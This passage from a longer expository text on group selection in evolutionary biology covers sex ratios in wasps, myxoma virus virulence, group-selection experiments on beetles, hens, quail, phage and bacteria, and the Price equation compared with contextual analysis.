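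Fisher's process does not protect the species, however. Hamilton imagined a Y chromosome that makes its carriers father only sons, and which spreads because every son inherits it. If one male in 1,000 carries it at first and each female has two offspring, the expected number of females falls below one by the 15th generation.

### The prediction and the facts

Williams asked what the sex ratio would be if it had evolved for the good of the group. A few males can usually fertilize many females, so a population grows fastest if most of its members are female. A population in danger of exhausting its food would do better with a surplus of males, which would slow its growth. Williams therefore expected group selection to produce animals that adjusted the sex of their young to the population's needs, whereas individual selection would keep investment in sons and daughters equal.

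Williams reported that the sex ratio was close to one "in all well-studied animals of obligate sexuality", including people, fruit flies and farm animals. He counted this as strong evidence against group selection. Here he tested group selection against evidence instead of dismissing it as unnecessary. Sober (2022), in *Philosophy in Science*, calls the argument very good reasoning apart from its factual mistake.

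An even ratio is weaker evidence in species that pair for life, because it also maximizes the number of breeding pairs, so both hypotheses can predict it. The evidence is stronger in species in which a few males mate with many females. Hamilton noted that such mammals and birds often have surplus males that do not breed, and that their sex ratios at birth are not female-biased. These populations could grow faster with fewer males, but selection has not reduced the proportion of males born.

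Williams wrongly thought that even sex ratios were nearly universal. Many insects and mites produce far more daughters than sons, and Sober notes that biologists already knew this in 1966. Even so, people continued to apply the argument to large, outbreeding populations. In 2013, readers of the Why Evolution Is True post *Another case of individual selection trumping group selection* were still debating whether group selection would imply a female-biased sex ratio in humans.

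### Hamilton's patches

Hamilton found that Fisher had assumed that males compete for mates across the whole population, but in many small insects they do not. Hamilton imagined females that search for isolated food items, such as fly pupae, and lay their eggs there. The young grow up there and mate with one another. The sons never mate anywhere else, while the mated daughters fly off to find new hosts.

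If *n* mothers share each host and have equally large broods, the favoured proportion of sons is

(*n* − 1) / 2*n*.

| Mothers per host | Favoured proportion of sons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, or just enough to fertilize the daughters |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 45% |
| Very many | Close to 50% |

Fisher's even ratio is therefore the limiting case, when so many mothers share a host that their sons compete almost entirely with unrelated males.

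In a simple example, two mothers have 20 young each. An "even" mother has 10 sons and 10 daughters, and a "biased" mother has 5 sons and 15 daughters. Hamilton measured a mother's success by adding the number of her daughters to the number of females her sons fertilize. If an even mother and a biased mother share a host, they have 15 sons and 25 daughters between them, so each son fertilizes 25/15 females on average.

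- Even mother: 10 + (10 × 25/15) = 26.7
- Biased mother: 15 + (5 × 25/15) = 23.3

When two mothers lay in the same host, one that produces equal numbers of sons and daughters passes on more genes than one that produces mostly daughters, because her sons fertilize many of the other mother's daughters. But more mated daughters leave a host when both mothers produce mostly daughters than when both produce equal numbers.

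| Mothers sharing the host | Daughters sent out | Success of each mother | Total success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two even | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| One even, one biased | 25 | 26.7 (even), 23.3 (biased) | 50 |
| Two biased | 30 | 30 | 60 |

If mothers pair up at random, biased mothers do better overall. A biased mother scores 3.3 more than an even mother would with the same partner: 23.3 instead of 20 beside an even mother, and 30 instead of 26.7 beside a biased one. Although a biased mother scores less than an even one on the same host, her type spreads, like the altruists in Wilson's two-group example. Unlike those altruists, biased mothers don't need to be grouped together more often than chance for their type to spread.

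An even stronger bias toward daughters would lower a mother's score. If she has 2 sons and 18 daughters and shares a host with a mother who has 5 sons and 15 daughters, she scores 27.4, less than the 30 she would get with 5 sons.

The balance point is 25% because, at that ratio, a mother who replaces a daughter with a son gains as much as she loses. When a quarter of each mother's offspring are sons, there are three females for each male, so an extra son fertilizes about three. Half of these would otherwise have mated with his brothers, so his mother gains only 1.5. To have him, she gives up a daughter, worth 1, and her sons lose their half share of the chance to mate with that daughter, worth another 0.5, for a total loss of 1.5.

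Hamilton thought his ratio was "unbeatable", meaning no other ratio could do better against it, but his analysis was approximate. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, derived the equilibrium more carefully. They also covered wasps and other animals whose males develop from unfertilized eggs. Inbreeding makes mothers in these species more closely related to their daughters than to their sons, which lowers the favoured proportion of sons for two mothers from 25% to about 21%.

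### Wasps, mites and bark beetles

Hamilton listed insects and mites in which brothers usually mate with their sisters. Males made up less than 10% of a typical brood in the fig wasp *Blastophaga psenes*, about 7% in the mite *Acarophenax tribolii* and about 2% in the parasitic wasp *Melittobia acasta*. In most of these species, the mother can control the sex of her young by fertilizing an egg or leaving it unfertilized.

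Bark beetles were useful for comparison because related species mate in different ways. In *Poecilips gedeanus*, whose few males mate before the females disperse, only 21 of 196 beetles reared from 18 broods were male. In *Carposinus perakensis*, which leaves its birthplace before mating, 26 of 58 young adults were male. Other bark beetles also mate after dispersing, with up to eight females joining one male, and they too have an even sex ratio. The shortage of males therefore goes with inbreeding rather than with the number of females per male.

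The beetle *Dendroctonus monticolae* did not fit the pattern. Only about a third were male, although fewer than 1% of the females in one study had mated before dispersing. Hamilton conceded that so little inbreeding could not explain the bias, and suggested that the sample might not have been typical.

A stronger test is whether the same species changes its sex ratio when the number of mothers changes. In 1980 John Werren studied *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. A female alone on a host lays mostly daughters. If a second female adds four eggs to a brood of 2 sons and 18 daughters, she scores 4 by Hamilton's measure if she lays four daughters, but 12.4 if she lays three sons and one daughter, because her sons can mate with the first female's daughters. Werren found that second females laid a higher proportion of sons, especially when their broods were small compared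 with the first.

The second wasp's behaviour does not maximize the group's output. The first brood already has enough males, so more mated females would leave the host if the second wasp laid only daughters. The wasps' behaviour therefore reflects competition within groups as well as differences between them.

Allen Herre tested the theory on fig wasps in Panama in 1985. The mothers enter a fig, lay their eggs and die inside, so a biologist can count them. The proportion of sons rose with the number of mothers in a fig. For the same number of mothers, the species that inbred more produced fewer sons, as expected from Taylor and Bulmer's calculation. Seger and Stubblefield reviewed the models and concluded that organisms often change their sex ratios as theory predicts, at least qualitatively. The wrong sex ratio can greatly reduce fitness, so selection on it should be strong.

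### Is the bias evidence of group selection?

In 1981 the ecologist Robert Colwell argued in *Nature* that group selection is involved in the evolution of these biased ratios. Within any host that has both types of mother, the one with the more even brood does better. The bias can spread only because hosts with more daughters send out more colonists, which is the kind of group advantage Williams' test was meant to detect.

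Colwell's article drew two replies in *Nature* the next year, both titled *Female-biased sex ratios*, from Charlesworth and Toro (1982) and from Borgia (1982). The main alternative to Colwell's reading is that a mother has fewer sons because brothers waste her investment when they compete for the same females. On this view she maximizes the number of her own grandchildren, and the number of colonists the host sends out is a consequence.

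To compare these readings, suppose every host sends out exactly 20 mated females, however many hatch. Brothers still compete for mates, but groups no longer differ in output. When an even mother shares a host with a biased mother, the even mother now scores 21.3 and the biased mother 18.7. Two mothers of the same type score 20 each. The even type spreads, and the favoured proportion of sons returns to one half. So competition between brothers does not produce the bias unless groups also differ in output.

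Colwell's critics answer that if only 20 females can leave, sisters compete for places just as brothers compete for mates, so a mother gains nothing by replacing sons with daughters. Both accounts give the right sex ratio in both cases, so counting wasps cannot decide between them. The accounts differ over whether "individual selection" means selection within groups or a comparison of mothers across all groups.

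Williams' test used the first meaning. It compared Fisher's ratio, which selection within a population favours, with the ratio that makes groups productive. By that standard, female-biased sex ratios in wasps are evidence that selection between groups has affected a trait, though not that it acted alone. Pure group selection would leave only enough sons to fertilize the daughters. When two mothers lay eggs in each host, selection favours 25% sons, a compromise between that minimum and an even ratio. Biologists still disagree about whether to call such a compromise a group adaptation.

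In 1967, Hamilton objected to the common idea that biased sex ratios are adaptations of populations. He argued that even occasional outbreeding should destroy such an adaptation, because stray males that entered the mostly female groups would find many mates and spread the genes that had caused their mothers to produce sons. But as Sober notes, Hamilton acknowledged in a footnote to the same paper that the model can be described in terms of selection within and between groups.

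Genes within the same individual can also favour different sex ratios. Steven Frank pointed out in 1986 that genes inherited only through mothers gain from an excess of daughters, while most other genes, which pass equally to sons and daughters, favour equal investment in the two sexes. Hamilton calculated that when ten mothers shared a host, a Y-chromosome gene controlling the sex ratio would favour 90% sons, while a gene acting in the mother would favour 45%. A biologist looking for the lowest level of selection may therefore have to consider selection on genes within the organism.

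### What Williams accepted in 1992

According to Sober, Williams acknowledged in *Natural Selection: Domains, Levels, and Challenges* (1992) that Hamilton's model can be framed as selection within and between groups. This was a significant concession, because in 1966 he had offered the sex ratio as evidence that group selection was unimportant.

He also argued for selection among clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. One clade may outlast another or split into more species. The encyclopedia entry *George C. Williams (biologist)* reports that he had come to think the replacement of one allele by another within populations could not explain some long-term trends, or why some lineages produce more species than others. In 1966 he had wanted biologists to try to explain everything by allele replacement within populations.

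In a 1990s interview that Trivers, Dawkins and colleagues (2010) reprint in *George C. Williams*, Williams accepted that selection occurs above the level of the individual and the family, but still doubted that the kind Wynne-Edwards had proposed was a strong force. He also kept what Sober and Wilson call Williams' principle. If a trait exists for the good of something and arose by natural selection, he said, selection must have acted on "those somethings".

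### A virus that killed too quickly

Biologists have also looked for group selection in disease. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, the most common strains killed about 70% to 95%. Frank Fenner and his colleagues measured the strains' lethality in laboratory rabbits that had no inherited resistance, so the drop in death rate came from a change in the virus and not only in the wild rabbits.

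Richard Lewontin used the case as an example of group selection in 1970. All the viruses in one rabbit form a group. Within the rabbit, a virus that multiplies faster leaves more copies than its neighbours, but if the rabbit dies quickly, the whole group dies too. Mosquitoes spread the virus by biting living rabbits, so a less deadly group has longer to reach new hosts. On this account, the virus became milder because selection between groups of viruses outweighed selection within them.

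The rival explanation is a trade-off between how easily a virus spreads and how long its host stays infectious. Suppose three strains differ as follows.

| Strain | New infections per day | Days infectious | Total new infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Intermediate | 0.4 | 20 | 8 |
| Mild | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |

The intermediate strain spreads best because the deadly one kills its hosts too soon and the mild one produces too little virus in the skin for mosquitoes to pick up. Around 1980, Roy Anderson and Robert May studied this trade-off and used the myxoma data to argue that selection need not make parasites harmless. Their explanation also fits the fact that the most successful strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

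The trade-off works even if each rabbit carries only one strain. In that case no strain gains by outgrowing another in the same rabbit, so restraint is not altruism. Lewontin's account requires faster strains to crowd out milder ones in rabbits that carry both. Records of which strains were common across Australia do not show whether this happened often enough to matter.

Sober and Wilson nevertheless used the virus in 1998 as one of their main examples of group selection, alongside female-biased sex ratios. The philosopher Robert A. Wilson concluded that the case fails as a test of group selection. The difficulty is again partly about definitions. Viruses in the same rabbit affect one another's survival by keeping the rabbit alive or killing it, so they are a group in Sober and Wilson's sense. By that definition, the trade-off itself involves selection between groups. A biologist who treats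 each infection as an individual would describe the same process as individual selection.

The sex ratio is the better test because biologists can watch it change as more mothers share a host. An equivalent test for the virus would compare strains that usually have a rabbit to themselves with strains that usually share one, to see whether the strains that share evolve to be deadlier.

The virus did not keep getting milder. Wild rabbits evolved resistance, and in one area the proportion killed by a standard strain fell from about 90% to about 25% within seven years. A resistant rabbit can clear a mild infection quickly, so a more aggressive virus may remain infectious for longer. Peter Kerr and his colleagues reported in 2017 that Australian viruses collected in the 1990s were again extremely deadly to non-resistant laboratory rabbits. Many of these rabbits died after their immune systems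 collapsed, often without the swollen skin lesions that the original virus caused.

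## Experiments that selected whole groups, 1976 to 2025

Breeders change cattle and wheat by choosing which individuals reproduce. In the 1970s Michael Wade, who soon afterwards listed the five assumptions behind the older models, chose between whole populations instead. If selection above the individual was as weak as Williams thought, this should have had little effect.

### Flour beetles

The red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, feeds and breeds in flour, so a small container of flour can hold a complete population. Wade started each population with 16 adults, counted the adults 37 days later and then used some of the populations to found new ones. He kept 48 populations in each of four treatments:

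- **High:** He divided the population with the most adults into sets of 16, each of which founded a new population. He then did the same with the second largest, and so on, until he had 48 new populations.
- **Low:** He followed the same procedure but began with the population with the fewest adults.
- **No selection between groups:** Every population founded exactly one successor, so only selection within populations could act.
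- **Random:** He chose the parent populations by chance.

The selection was severe. A population of 200 adults supplies 12 sets of 16, so the four largest populations could found all 48 populations in the next round.

Wade published the results in 1976 and 1977. The high and low lines responded within three or four rounds, and at times they differed from the controls by more than 200%. The populations without selection between groups shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds. Much of the effect of selection in the high line was to prevent this decline.

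He attributed the decline to individual selection. Flour beetles eat the eggs and pupae of their own species, which feeds the cannibal but shrinks its population. Inbreeding may also have contributed, since nine rounds with 16 founders each produce about as much inbreeding as one mating between a brother and a sister. But inbreeding cannot explain why the high and low lines diverged, because it affected both.

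Wade then tested the beetles to find out what had changed. Differences in fecundity, development time, body weight and cannibalism each accounted for part of the response. Development time mattered partly because he counted only adults, so a population whose young matured more slowly scored lower on day 37 even if just as many eventually grew up. Selection between groups acts on whatever determines a group's success, which Wade measured by the number of adults on that day.

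### Why the populations responded so strongly

Choosing large populations has a lasting effect only if they tend to found large populations. The heritability of a group trait is the fraction of a difference between parent populations that reappears between their daughter populations.

In most of the older models, a gene had the same effect regardless of which other individuals lived alongside its bearer. If each beetle's genes affected only its own output, the size of a population would depend on a simple sum over its members. The averages of groups of 16 founders drawn at random would have only a sixteenth of the variance found among individual beetles, so an experimenter choosing between populations would have little variation to select from.

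Cannibalism does not fit this assumption. If an allele makes each adult eat two fewer eggs, the adult loses some food and the beetles that laid the eggs benefit. Breeding from the most prolific beetles in a container would not favour this allele, because the extra surviving offspring belong to other beetles. Breeding from the most productive containers would favour it, because 32 more eggs survive in a container where all 16 founders carry it. Geneticists call the effect of one individual's genes on the traits of others an indirect genetic effect.

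Some genes also matter only in combination. Slow development does a beetle little harm if the adults around it leave pupae alone, but a lot if they eat them. A parent passes on only half its genes, and mating breaks up many of the combinations. But sixteen founders from one population carry much of its mixture of genes, including those of both the slow developers and the adults that leave pupae alone.

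High heritability can make up for weak selection. Suppose selection within groups lowers a trait by 10 units among the parents and 15% of that change is heritable, while selection between groups raises the trait by 5 units and 60% of that change is heritable. The first effect lowers the trait in the offspring by 1.5 units and the second raises it by 3, so the trait rises by 1.5 units even though selection between groups is only half as strong as selection within them.

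### What the experimenter supplies

Wade created the conditions that Williams had doubted would occur in nature. He ended most populations after a single round, allowed no migrants, and drew all the founders of each new population from one parent population. His experiment therefore shows that populations can respond to selection, but not that they undergo this kind of selection in nature. Williams' arguments about slow turnover and migration concern nature, so a laboratory result cannot refute them. Wade's result does refute the stronger idea that groups lack the heritable differences for selection to act on.

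Artificial selection also has an advantage over field studies. Bashey and Lively (2009) point out that field methods can show that group traits affect individual fitness, but not whether a population will evolve in response. In an artificial selection experiment, the experimenter decides what makes a group successful and then measures the response.

Later experimenters mostly got positive results. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection 14 group selection in the laboratory*, Wade's student Charles Goodnight reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that group selection had been effective in every one. Marín, Clark and colleagues (2026), a team that included Wade, searched the literature for evidence of selection at more than one level. In the preprint of their review, *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric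 review*, they counted 280 supporting studies, 180 in the laboratory and 100 in natural settings.

These totals do not show how often group selection occurs, because the review set out to collect studies that found it. The reviewers also caution that some studies with no group-level effect probably went unpublished, according to Indiana University's *IU biologist’s landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026). The totals are better evidence of the range of organisms that can respond to group selection. In one experiment, yeast evolved clusters visible to the naked eye after 600 rounds of selection for larger groups.

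### Hens selected by the cage

Laying hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes fatally, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit injuries. If a breeder selects the individual hens that lay the most eggs, some of them may be doing well at their cage-mates' expense.

William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, had seen selection produce this kind of behaviour in flour beetles. For his doctoral thesis, he selected beetles that could survive in groups on very little food. As he told Prosocial World (2016), they evolved to grow faster, pupate first and eat the slower pupae.

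In 1982 Muir began an experiment with White Leghorn hens, described in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir 1996). He housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. He also maintained an unselected control line, with about the same number of breeders, in single-bird cages. The selected line changed as follows between the second and sixth generations.

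| Selected hens in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the additional eggs came from hens living longer. At the old laying rate of 0.52 eggs a day, hens that survived for 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs, 90 more than before. The higher laying rate accounts for most of the remaining 56. Most of the improvement in survival occurred by the third generation, while the laying rate continued to rise by about 4% per generation.

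In the sixth generation, 9.1% of the control hens died, almost the same proportion as in the selected line. The control hens lived alone, so the selected hens were about as safe in shared cages as unselected hens were in single cages. Muir suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim their beaks. However, this control does not show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages in the later years. If conditions in the shared cages improved during the experiment, some of the fall from 68% was not due to selection.

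Muir's 1996 experiment had no line bred from the best layer in each cage, although people often say that it did and that the line became killers. But Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, write that individual selection reduced survival when Muir and his colleagues compared it with group selection in birds from the same base population. They report that the individually selected hens pecked feathers extensively, died more often from cannibalism and laid fewer eggs per year.

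Muir told Prosocial World that only the speed of the hens' response had really surprised him. Breeders measure a response by realized heritability, which is the offspring's improvement divided by the selection differential. The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceeded the average. If the chosen families survive 50 days longer than average and their offspring survive 20 days longer, realized heritability is 0.4. It should not exceed 1 in ordinary breeding, because parents cannot pass on more than their whole advantage, but it did in the first generations of Muir's hens.

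### Quail caged with relatives or strangers

The quail experiment helps explain how this was possible. Muir and his colleagues bred Japanese quail for weight at 43 days. Each 61-by-61-centimetre cage held 16 birds, which shared a feeding trough about 15 centimetres long. Japanese quail fight and sometimes eat one another. The researchers recorded a weight of zero for any bird that died before it was weighed.

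The researchers ran two lines: a kin line, in which all 16 birds in a cage had the same father, and another in which no two birds in a cage did. In both lines, they used the same standard statistical method to estimate each bird's breeding value, the genetic contribution it would make to its offspring, and bred from the birds with the highest estimates. The method uses relatives' records to improve its estimates, so when relatives share a cage, a bird's estimate also depends on how well its cage did. In effect, the researchers gave each cage-mate's weight 23% as much importance as the bird's own weight in the kin line, and none in the other line.

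They selected a new set of parents every few weeks, and about five of these rounds made up a full generation. The table shows the results of 18 rounds.

| | Cages of relatives | Cages of non-relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Weight gained per round | 1.30 g (standard error 0.31) | 0.13 g (standard error 0.40) |
| Gain expected from theory | 1.8 g | 0.1 g |
| Mortality in rounds 10–18 | 6.6% | 8.5% |

The kin line gained ten times as much weight per round as the other line. A bad batch of vitamins lowered the birds' weights in the sixth round, but comparing the two lines removes its effect.

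To calculate the expected gains, the researchers estimated how much the quail's genes affected their own weights and those of their cage-mates. They expressed the genetic variation in each effect as a variance, the average squared difference from the mean. The variance was 24.6 for direct effects, those on a bird's own weight, but only 1.04 for a bird's effect on any one cage-mate. The covariance between the two effects was −1.2, so genes that made a bird heavier had a slight tendency to make its cage-mates lighter. The remaining variance, from other causes, was 124.5.

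In a cage of 16 unrelated birds, the variance in individual weight is

24.6 + (15 × 1.04) + 124.5 = 164.7.

But each bird affects 15 others, so the variance in its total genetic effect on the cage's weight is

24.6 + (2 × 15 × −1.2) + (15² × 1.04) = 222.6.

The heritable variance in birds' total effects on their cage is therefore about 1.35 times the variance in observed weights. A bird's effect on any one neighbour is too small to notice, but it becomes the largest part of the total because it applies to 15 neighbours. With this much hidden variation, offspring can improve by more than their parents' measured advantage, as Muir's hens did.

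These figures also show why individual selection among strangers achieved so little. Choosing heavy birds improves the next generation only to the extent that heavy birds also have good total effects. The covariance between weight and total effect is 24.6 − (15 × 1.2) = 6.6, so the harm that heavy birds do to their neighbours cancels almost three-quarters of the direct benefit. Multiplying 6.6 by the intensity of selection in each round (0.23) and dividing by the standard deviation of weight (12.8 grams) gives an expected gain of 0.12 grams per round.

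A bird that lives with half-siblings shares a quarter of its genes with them by descent. If it carries genes for harming its neighbours, they tend to carry the same genes and harm it in return, so its own weight is a better indicator of its effect on others. The covariance rises to (0.75 × 6.6) + (0.25 × 222.6) = 60.6. The expected gain is then almost 1 gram per round, even if the breeder ignores the cage's performance.

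Biologists who prefer Hamilton's theory can therefore call much of this result kin selection. The experiment does not separate the effect of relatedness from that of the importance given to the cage, because housing relatives together changed both. The observed gain of 1.30 grams lies between the 1 gram expected from relatedness alone and the 1.8 grams expected from both, and its margin of error is too wide to exclude either. Muir's hens also had both advantages, since each family consisted of at least half-sisters.

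In a companion experiment, Muir and his colleagues estimated each quail's effect on its neighbours directly and bred from the birds with the best total effects. That line gained 0.52 grams per round, more than the line housed with strangers but less than the line housed with kin. Caging relatives together was also easier for a farmer.

The researchers also concluded that conditions that favour multilevel selection may be common in nature, because they calculated that cages of half-siblings would produce nearly the best possible response if selection gave the group as little as 20% weight. This conclusion is less certain than the experimental result, because the calculation depends on how strongly the quail affected one another, and 16 birds at a trough with less than a centimetre of space each probably affect one another more than most wild birds do.

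### A virus under two patterns of migration

In 2006, Benjamin Kerr and his colleagues reported an experiment in which they reduced the experimenter's role by not choosing the successful groups. They grew the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T4, a virus that infects it, in a large network of small wells and regularly moved some of the contents from one well to another. Migrants could come only from nearby wells in one treatment and from anywhere in the network in the other.

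Two kinds of virus evolved, which the researchers called rapacious and prudent. Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones when the two shared a well, but prudent viruses were more productive when they had a well to themselves. Prudent viruses prevailed when migration was local, and rapacious ones prevailed when it was not.

As in Werfel and Bar-Yam's simulations, when migration is local, the descendants of unrestrained individuals suffer from the damage their ancestors did. If migrants can come from anywhere, rapacious viruses keep reaching wells full of prudent ones and displacing them, as one would expect from Maynard Smith's conditions for restraint.

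The experiment partly answers the objection to Wade's and Muir's work. Kerr's team decided how far viruses could travel, but the viruses' own reproduction determined which wells sent out the most migrants. Selection between groups therefore arose from how the population was spread out. Field biologists have yet to establish how often migration in nature is local enough to have this effect.

Bashey (2007) notes that Kerr's viruses, like parasites in another experiment published the following year, showed restraint by infecting fewer hosts, not by exploiting each host more gently. This differs somewhat from the restraint people usually imagine, because a virus that conserves the overall supply of bacteria may still kill every cell it enters.

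Where selection in a structured population favours low transmission, it may favour parasites that kill their hosts quickly. Leggett, Wild and colleagues, in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, point out that rapid exploitation of a host can itself lower transmission. A virus that bursts a bacterium early has had less time to copy itself, so it releases fewer copies. Mildness towards the host is therefore an unreliable sign of restraint for the good of the group.

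### Bacteria that evolved to change

Williams regarded mutations as mere copying errors, not as a way of providing for a species' future. Other biologists speculated for decades that selection might improve evolvability, the ability to produce useful heritable variation. Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence that it had.

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) tested the idea with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a still vial, cells that make cellulose form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. The mat then favours mutants that make no cellulose. When those mutants grow alone, they use up the oxygen below the surface, which favours mat-formers again. The experiment required each lineage to switch back and forth between the two types by mutation.

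Each cycle began with a single mat-forming cell in a vial. After six days, the researchers spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies of the other type. If they found one, they used it to start the next vial, which had three days to produce mat-formers again. A lineage that failed to produce the required type went extinct, and a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place. The experiment had four sets of eight competing lineages and lasted three years.

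In two sets, the successful lineages had lost a DNA repair gene, which raised their genome-wide mutation rates by about 300 and 350 times. A third set died out after 48 switches. In the fourth, mutation became much more frequent in one gene, while the general mutation rate stayed the same.

This gene helps break down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production, so disabling the gene produces a mat-former. The cell sometimes mistakenly duplicates a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of the gene. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so one extra copy of the sequence makes the cell misread the rest of the gene, which disables it. Losing the extra copy restores the gene, and so does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three.

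The copying machinery slips more often when there are more copies. In cells with five extra copies, these mutations were more than 10,000 times as frequent as in the ancestor. As lineages came to rely on this switch, the proportion that went extinct at each transition fell from 26% to 10%.

The lineages reached this point through many small steps. Some earlier mutations had damaged the gene's product, and others had compensated by making cells read the gene more often. Frequent reading also makes copying errors more likely. Each of these mutations spread because it produced the type that did well in the current vial, and the higher mutation rate was at first a side effect.

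A follow-up experiment shows more clearly that selection between lineages then favoured this readiness. Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a mat-former with one extra copy of the sequence. They made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only a day for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and others by gaining more copies. Either change gave the cells the type they needed that day, but every lineage that had lost its copy failed to switch back the next day and died out. After ten switches, the survivors had an average of eight extra copies, and some had up to 16.

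Both kinds of lineage succeeded on the first day, so that success cannot explain this difference. They differed in what their descendants could do next. The lineages that gained copies therefore meet Williams' demand for evidence that cannot be explained at the level of the individual cell. The switch also meets his standard of good design better than a general rise in mutation does, because it works in both directions and affects mainly one gene rather than the whole genome.

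Williams was still right that each mutation is an error. The cell does not foresee a need to change, and copying errors are as common when they are useless as when they are useful. Selection preserved an error-prone place in the genome because the same two challenges kept recurring. This switch would have been of little use to a lineage that faced new challenges each time.

The experiment has less bearing on altruism. Since a single cell founded every vial, each lineage began without rivals inside it, and a cell that switched readily did not have to sacrifice itself for others. Early switching could help the cell's own descendants by giving them more time to acquire other useful mutations. Among switches from mat-former to the other type, secondary mutations accompanied 21% of those that used the repeated sequence and 6% of those that did not.

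Barnett and colleagues call their selection regime contrived and say that such strict conditions are probably uncommon in nature. They suggest disease-causing bacteria as an exception. A host's immune system repeatedly destroys most of an infection, and the survivors must vary again to persist. Many such bacteria have similar error-prone repeats in genes that affect how they interact with their surroundings. The resemblance is good reason to suspect a similar history, but nobody recorded which lineages died out as these repeats evolved.

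## Measuring group selection in wild populations since 1987

Wade, Muir and Kerr's team set up the groups in their experiments, but in the wild a biologist can only record which animals or plants survive and breed, and then try to work out how much of their success came from their own traits and how much from their groups. Comparing the groups' output is not enough, because a group of healthy animals will do well even if none of them affects any other.

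### The Price equation

Selection raises the average of a trait only if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. George Price showed in 1970 that the change selection makes within a generation is

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*),

where *z* is an individual's trait and *w* is its fitness divided by the population's average. Two years later he split the change into two parts for a population that lives in groups. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, gives the version for groups of equal size:

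change in average trait = average of Cov(*w*, *z*) within groups + Cov(*W*, *Z*) between groups.

The capital letters stand for group averages. The within-group term compares each individual with others in its own group, and the between-group term compares the groups with one another.

In Wilson's example of altruism, one group had 20% altruists and 0.9 times the average fitness, while the other had 80% altruists and 1.1 times the average fitness. Each group differs from the mean by 0.3 in its share of altruists and by 0.1 in fitness, so the between-group term is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Altruists do worse than their group-mates, so the within-group term is negative, at −0.014. The two terms sum to 0.016, which raises the altruists' share from 50% to 51.6%.

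Hamilton once thought that biologists should treat group selection "with reserve" because it had no mathematical foundation. According to Sober's *A Philosopher Looks at the Units of Selection* (2008), Hamilton withdrew his rejection of it after Price's work. He and many others took the two terms of Price's equation to measure individual selection and group selection.

### Fast herds and slow herds

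Sober also describes a case that challenges this reading. One herd of zebras is all fast and another is all slow, and the fast herd is less likely to die out. Speed does not vary within either herd, so the within-group term is zero and the equation attributes the whole change to the groups. But the fast herd may survive better only because each of its zebras is better at outrunning predators. The herd's safety would then be a fortuitous benefit, as in Williams' herd of fleet deer.

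In 1987 Heisler and Damuth proposed a different method, contextual analysis, which they took from the social sciences. It treats the group's average as one more characteristic of each individual in the group, and estimates how well the two characteristics together predict fitness:

*w* = β₁*z* + β₂*Z* + error (leaving out a constant).

β₁ is the effect of an individual's own trait when the group's average stays the same. β₂ is the effect of moving an individual to a group with a higher average without changing the individual. On this approach, group selection requires that β₂ is not zero. The change in the average trait is β₁ times the variance among individuals plus β₂ times the variance among group averages.

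Suppose a fast zebra leaves three offspring and a slow one leaves one, whichever herd it lives in. Herd A has eight fast zebras and two slow ones, and herd B has two fast and eight slow. Herd A produces 26 offspring and herd B 14. If offspring are as fast as their parents, 30 of the 40 are fast, so the share of fast zebras rises from 50% to 75%. The Price equation assigns 16 of these 25 percentage points to selection within herds and 9 to selection between them.

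Contextual analysis attributes none of the selection to the herds. A fast zebra's relative fitness is 1.5 and a slow one's is 0.5 in both herds, so β₁, the effect of a zebra's own speed, is 1 and β₂, the effect of its herd's average speed, is 0. The herd's average helps a little in predicting a zebra's fitness, but only when the zebra's own speed is unknown.

The method does not help with Sober's original herds. If one herd is all fast and the other all slow, each zebra's speed equals its herd's average, and no regression can separate their effects. A biologist would have to find mixed herds, or move a fast zebra into the slow herd and see whether it did worse there.

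Sober and Wilson keep the Price equation but do not count these herds as groups with respect to speed. To apply this approach in the field, a biologist must first find out whether one animal's speed affects another's fitness. Okasha notes that contextual analysis is one way to find out.

### Groups with equal output

Contextual analysis has a weakness of its own under what biologists call soft selection, where every group has the same output. Okasha imagines fifty organisms, half large and half small, in five groups of ten. Each group produces exactly 20 offspring, but the large organisms take more than their share of the food. A small organism that lives with nine large ones leaves no offspring, while one that lives with eight other small ones and one large one leaves about 1.6. The share of small organisms falls from 50% to 29%.

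The between-group term of the Price equation is zero here because no group does better than any other. But β₂ is not zero, because an organism of any size does better among small neighbours. The table compares the two methods on all three examples, in percentage points.

| Trait | Price: within groups | Price: between groups | Contextual: own trait | Contextual: group average | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
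| Altruism in Wilson's two groups | −1.4 | +3.0 | −2.2 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Speed in mixed zebra herds | +16 | +9 | +25 | 0 | +25 |
| Small size, groups with equal output | −21 | 0 | −35 | +14 | −21 |

Sober and Wilson both told Okasha that soft selection involves no group selection, and it does seem odd to speak of group selection when the groups are equally successful. Okasha still prefers contextual analysis because it separates a real effect of the group from a side effect of its members' own traits. He explains the oddity by noting that a group's fitness can mean either the number of organisms it contributes to the next generation or the number of new groups it founds. Selection in the second sense requires groups to differ in success, but contextual analysis deals only with the first.

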